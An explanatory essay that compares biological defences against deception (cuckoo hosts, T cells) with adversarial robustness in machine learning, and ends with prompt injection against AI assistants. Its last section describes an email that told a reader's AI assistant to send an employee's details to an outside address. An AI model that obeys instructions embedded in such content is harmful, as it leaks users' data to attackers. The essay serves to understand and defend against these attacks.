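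Designers can also change how a system works, whereas selection can do so only through steps that are each useful. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from database security in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a system expects data, such as a name in a web form, and the database runs them. These attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, but are now rare on websites. Engineers found a way to send data separately from commands, so that the database can't treat it as a command.

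The defence took more than a decade to become standard. That delay looks very much like lag, but it ended, and programmers who use the defence correctly don't have to recognise each new attack.

Misimprinting also resembles what computer scientists call poisoning, in which an attacker alters a system's training data to teach it the wrong thing. Designers can check the data, compare the system with an earlier version and retrain it, but a warbler whose first brood is a cuckoo chick has nothing to compare the chick with.

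### False alarms and missed attacks

A filter for hostile emails faces the same choice as a host bird with an odd egg. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and missing one does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless email. The filter should block an email only if emails that suspicious are at least ten times as common among attacks as among harmless messages. The equivalent ratio for a reed warbler at 6% parasitism was 7.5, so both the filter and the warbler should let some deceivers through.

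This kind of equilibrium shows that accepting some deception can be the best choice given the available information, but not that better information is impossible to get. Designers can also make false alarms less harmful. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a safeguard that detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A needless question does much less harm than a broken egg, so the system can flag more transfers. If it asks too often, though, people may start approving requests without reading them.

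Designers may also decide that a defence isn't worth having. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out that a self-driving car will mostly see ordinary street signs and only rarely one that an attacker has altered. If robustness made the car worse at reading ordinary signs, its designers might be tempted to do without it. This resembles the explanation for why hosts accept cuckoo eggs when parasitism is rare. It therefore matters whether robustness has to reduce accuracy.

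### Does robustness have to reduce accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness conflicts with accuracy in an artificial example. A classifier must predict whether a hidden label is +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of many weaker features varies randomly around an average that is just above zero for one label and just below it for the other.

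Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with averages of 0.03 or −0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but a classifier that averages them gets the label right 99.9% of the time because the random variation mostly cancels out. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06, the average reverses and the classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

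No classifier can avoid this trade-off in the example. If its accuracy without an attack is 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate without an attack can be at most 76% accurate under attack.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard image datasets contain features that predict the category well but that an attacker can easily change. A cuckoo host may have a similar problem with egg colour, which is informative until cuckoos evolve eggs that match. How long a chick stays in the nest is harder to fake, which may be why it works as a defence for some Czech reed warblers.

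The proof depends on the two classes overlapping, meaning that even without an attack, some examples with one label look just like examples with the other. Yang and colleagues checked whether real pictures overlap this way by finding the most similar pair with different labels in each of four collections. They measured the difference between two pictures as the largest gap between any two corresponding brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

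| Pictures | Change allowed in typical tests | Smallest difference between categories |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. In every collection, the smallest difference between pictures in different categories is more than twice the allowed change, so an attacker can't move a picture halfway to another category. A classifier that assigned each altered picture to the nearest category would therefore always be right. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

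However, storing the pictures isn't enough to build that classifier, because "nearest" means nearest to any possible picture in the category, and a new photograph of a cat may be far from every stored cat picture. The result shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for these pictures, but not how to train one that also works on new pictures.

Some evidence suggests that better training can improve accuracy both with and without an attack. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to networks that read house numbers. With one training method, this raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% without an attack and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. But robust networks were still less accurate on ordinary pictures in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, so training methods have not closed the gap.

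Some tasks do have overlapping classes. An African cuckoo's egg may look exactly like the drongo's own, and a forged message may be identical to a real one. The receiver then needs other information, such as who sent the message.

### Rare attacks that become common

Selection on victims is weak when few of them meet an enemy. Ordinary training can similarly neglect rare errors, because it reduces the average error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) saw this in a very simple task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. A network had to tell which of two spheres a point was on, one with a radius of 1 and the other 1.3. The spheres were in a space of 500 dimensions, so 500 numbers described each point.

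In one test, researchers started a network with settings that classified every point correctly, then trained it further. Its average loss, a measure of error, fell, but its worst-case loss rose. After 1,000 training steps, they could find adversarial examples again.

An attack's rarity is a weaker obstacle for designers than for natural selection, provided that designers find the attack first, because they can then make it common in training, as adversarial training does. A fish can't practise against tentacled snakes it has never met.

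Successful attacks on an artificial system may not stay rare if the attacker can make many attempts. Suppose a trick works once in 1,000 attempts. A cuckoo that lays eight eggs in a season has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once, while a program that makes 5,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance. The attacker can then repeat the successful version against every copy of the system.

Identical copies of a network make this worse, because they lack the kind of variation that protects drongos, whose eggs differ from female to female. Using several different networks might help less than we would expect, though. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks trained separately on similar data rely on the same weak features, so an attack on one often works on another.

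Repeated attempts can also reveal an attacker. David C recommends monitoring for failed actions, because attackers will probably have to refine their method before it works. Monitoring doesn't help if the attacker has a private copy of the system to practise on.

### What attackers and defenders stand to lose

A cuckoo loses an offspring when a host throws out its egg, but an attacker whose email fails loses almost nothing. A successful attack could expose someone's tax documents. According to the life-dinner principle, the defender should be under more pressure to improve. But McLean and colleagues' objection applies here too, because total gains and losses matter more than those in one encounter. An attacker may depend on these attacks for a living, while most users may never encounter an attack.

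A software company can add up small risks in a way that a host species cannot. Suppose 100 million people use a product, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing $10,000 to an attack. The average loss is one cent per person, so hardly anyone would bother with their own defence. But together they lose $1 million a year, and the company could reasonably spend a large part of that to protect them all. It may spend much less if its customers bear the losses.

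The company may also have better tools than the attacker. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead by using its computing power, its knowledge of its own defences and its access to its models' inner workings. Unequal stakes could therefore favour either side in software, and they don't imply that defences must remain incomplete.

### The same weakness in immune cells and neural networks

T cells, a type of white blood cell, have to tell foreign molecules from the body's own. In a common simplified account, foreign molecules stay attached to the cell's receptors longer. The cell can't respond to each receptor separately, only to their combined signal. Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019) showed mathematically in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* that this makes the cell vulnerable in much the same way as a neural network.

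In their simplest model, the cell's response depends on the average binding time of all the attached molecules. Suppose the cell responds when the average is above 3 seconds. If 100 foreign molecules bind for 6 seconds each, it responds. If 1,000 other molecules that bind for 0.1 seconds each are also present, the average falls to 0.64 seconds and the cell does not respond, an effect biologists call antagonism.

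Rademaker and colleagues then applied a standard attack on neural networks to this model. The attack changes every input slightly in whichever direction does the most harm, which here meant adding many weakly binding molecules. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example likewise matter very little individually but together outweigh a reliable signal.

Cells have a partial defence called kinetic proofreading. A molecule must stay attached through several chemical steps to have its full effect, and one that detaches early seldom completes them. When the model includes proofreading, the response is the sum of the squared binding times divided by the sum of the binding times. The 1,000 weak molecules then reduce it only from 6 to about 5.2, and the cell still responds.

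The researchers used the same idea to protect a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. They darkened faint grey pixels before the network processed each picture, which removed most of the effect of small changes spread over the whole image. They also tested several pairs of digits with a second filter that averaged neighbouring pixels. Attackers could still succeed by changing a few pixels a lot, but the altered digits looked ambiguous to people too. Similarly, the molecules that best block T cells bind for just under the time needed to trigger a response.

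Other researchers have proposed that HIV escapes the immune system by evolving molecules that block T cells in this way, and Rademaker and colleagues suggest that some tumours may do the same. If so, the immune system is also in an arms race over recognition.

The immune-cell comparison supports a shared limit better than the cuckoo does, because the same mathematics describes immune cells and artificial classifiers. Rademaker and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible in biology if all receptors are equivalent, and they suspect that it may be impossible in general. But the proven limit applies to cells that treat all receptors alike and respond to the quality of molecules regardless of their number, and designers of artificial systems don't have to accept those conditions. The cells' defence may also be hard to transfer, because its equivalent for images, a filter that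 removes faint grey from handwritten digits, would ruin many photographs.

### Theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples

Some mathematical results seem to support the conclusion that artificial systems cannot be fully robust, without relying on biology. In Gilmer and colleagues' task with two spheres, one network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A deliberate search still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

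This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to its equator, whichever direction we choose for the poles. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the surface wrong. These errors are as far as possible from other points when they all lie in a cap around one pole. With 500 dimensions, even that cap reaches to within about a tenth of the radius of the equator, so most points are close to an error.

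In general, if a classifier is right on a share *p* of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance to an error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*n*.

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share *p* of values fall. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million would raise this limit only from 0.10 to 0.23.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose form suited the task, on unlimited data, and it had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the spheres even under attack. Gilmer and colleagues therefore claim only that defence on this task requires fewer errors overall, not that it is impossible.

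They also found that real networks can be far from any such limit. For handwritten digits, they worked out an arrangement of errors that would cover 1% of pictures but lie at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical picture. An ordinary network made errors on only 0.7% of pictures, but the average distance to its errors was 1.3. Networks that classify digits could therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

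Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem that applies even to a classifier that gets every ordinary picture right. It assumes that the classifier gives every possible picture a label and assigns the category in question to no more than half of them. It also assumes that pictures in the category aren't too concentrated in one part of the space of possible pictures. *U* measures the greatest concentration, and it equals 1 if the pictures are spread evenly over the whole space. In the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the chance that the classifier either gets a random picture wrong or fails after some change of total size ε is at least

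1 − *U* e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If *U* is 1, a change of total size 1 is enough to fool any classifier on more than 99% of pictures. But pictures in such a category would look like random noise. If each of the 3,072 brightness values in a category of CIFAR-10 pictures instead stayed within half of its range, *U* would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until the change size ε reached about 26. That is like changing every brightness value by nearly half of its range, which could easily turn one object into another.

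The theorem also guarantees little when the attacker can change each brightness value only slightly, as in the standard CIFAR-10 test. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier could avoid the theorem by answering "don't know" to most possible pictures. An attacker could still make it less useful by altering ordinary pictures so that it answers "don't know" to them too. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the pictures, the attacker's strength and how we measure changes.

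Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one category is concentrated in a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. If every category is concentrated and the categories are far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which apply to categories that are more spread out. The result doesn't provide a general way to find the classifier. Pal and colleagues suggest that natural pictures are probably concentrated, because people recognise them fairly reliably even after small changes.

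Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking high-resolution pictures to several sizes. They found that categories become more concentrated as resolution rises, so the theorems' assumptions fit high-resolution pictures badly. Yet smaller changes were enough to fool networks at higher resolutions. The researchers leave open whether this comes from the pictures themselves or from the design of the networks. If another kind of network didn't become easier to fool at higher resolution, design would be the likelier cause.

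### Guarantees within a stated range

Certified defences are the most direct evidence against the claim that robustness is impossible. They provide a proof that no change to a particular picture within a stated range, or radius, will alter the classifier's answer. If the original answer was correct, it stays correct under every attack in that range, including attacks nobody has thought of.

For example, the simple "cat" classifier described earlier gave a picture of a cat a score of 0.5. If the attacker can change each brightness value by only 4/255, half the earlier limit, the score can fall by at most about 0.48. It stays above zero, so the answer is certain to remain "cat".

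Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee for complicated networks. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and chooses the network's most common answer. A small change to the picture barely affects the noisy copies as a whole, so it can't change the most common answer when a large majority of copies share it. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share *p* of copies get the same answer, no change with a total size below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result.

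With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 99%, the guarantee covers changes up to a total size of about 1.16. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a total size of 1.74, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The program also has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the stated radius is too large.

Pal and colleagues report that certified defences give useful guarantees for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is therefore sometimes possible to guarantee an artificial system's answers against an attacker. These results don't show that a system can be both accurate and robust on every picture, because each guarantee covers one picture and a limited range of changes. Robustness is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter. Pal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always answers "dog", whose answer no attacker can change. It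 would be right 95% of the time if 95% of the pictures were dogs.

The guarantees also don't cover every kind of deception. Yang and colleagues warn that attackers could do much more than make small changes to brightness values. A cuckoo's egg differs from the dunnock eggs around it by far more than any such change. A useful range of allowed changes is even harder to define for text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of an email and an attacker can write the same instruction in countless ways.

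### Can prompt injection be eliminated?

In December 2025, David C wrote that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. A database treats commands and data differently, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to prioritise its instructions, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. David C suggests treating language models as "inherently confusable" and not using them where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

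OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, writing that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported that outside experts also saw the risk as "a feature not a bug". OpenAI's admission is more credible because the company has a commercial interest in people trusting its browser.

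In March 2026, OpenAI explained that filters often miss the more sophisticated attacks on AI assistants because detecting them can be as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. One email from 2025 looked like an ordinary message about company restructuring, but it asked the reader's AI assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user made one particular request.

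Both organisations therefore recommend limiting the harm that a successful attack can do. OpenAI compares an AI system to a customer service worker who can give refunds only up to a fixed amount, however convincing the customer is. David C describes a rule under which a model reading a stranger's email has no more access than the stranger would. The attacker might still fool the model but would gain little. The Czech reed warblers' time limit similarly reduces the harm from a cuckoo chick without requiring the parents to recognise one.

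These are judgements about current language models, not proofs about every possible system. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human worker, although using one might not always be practical or affordable. David C's main reason would no longer apply if someone built a language model that reliably kept instructions separate from data. But that model could still treat a false statement in the data as true, such as an emailed claim that a supplier has changed its bank account.
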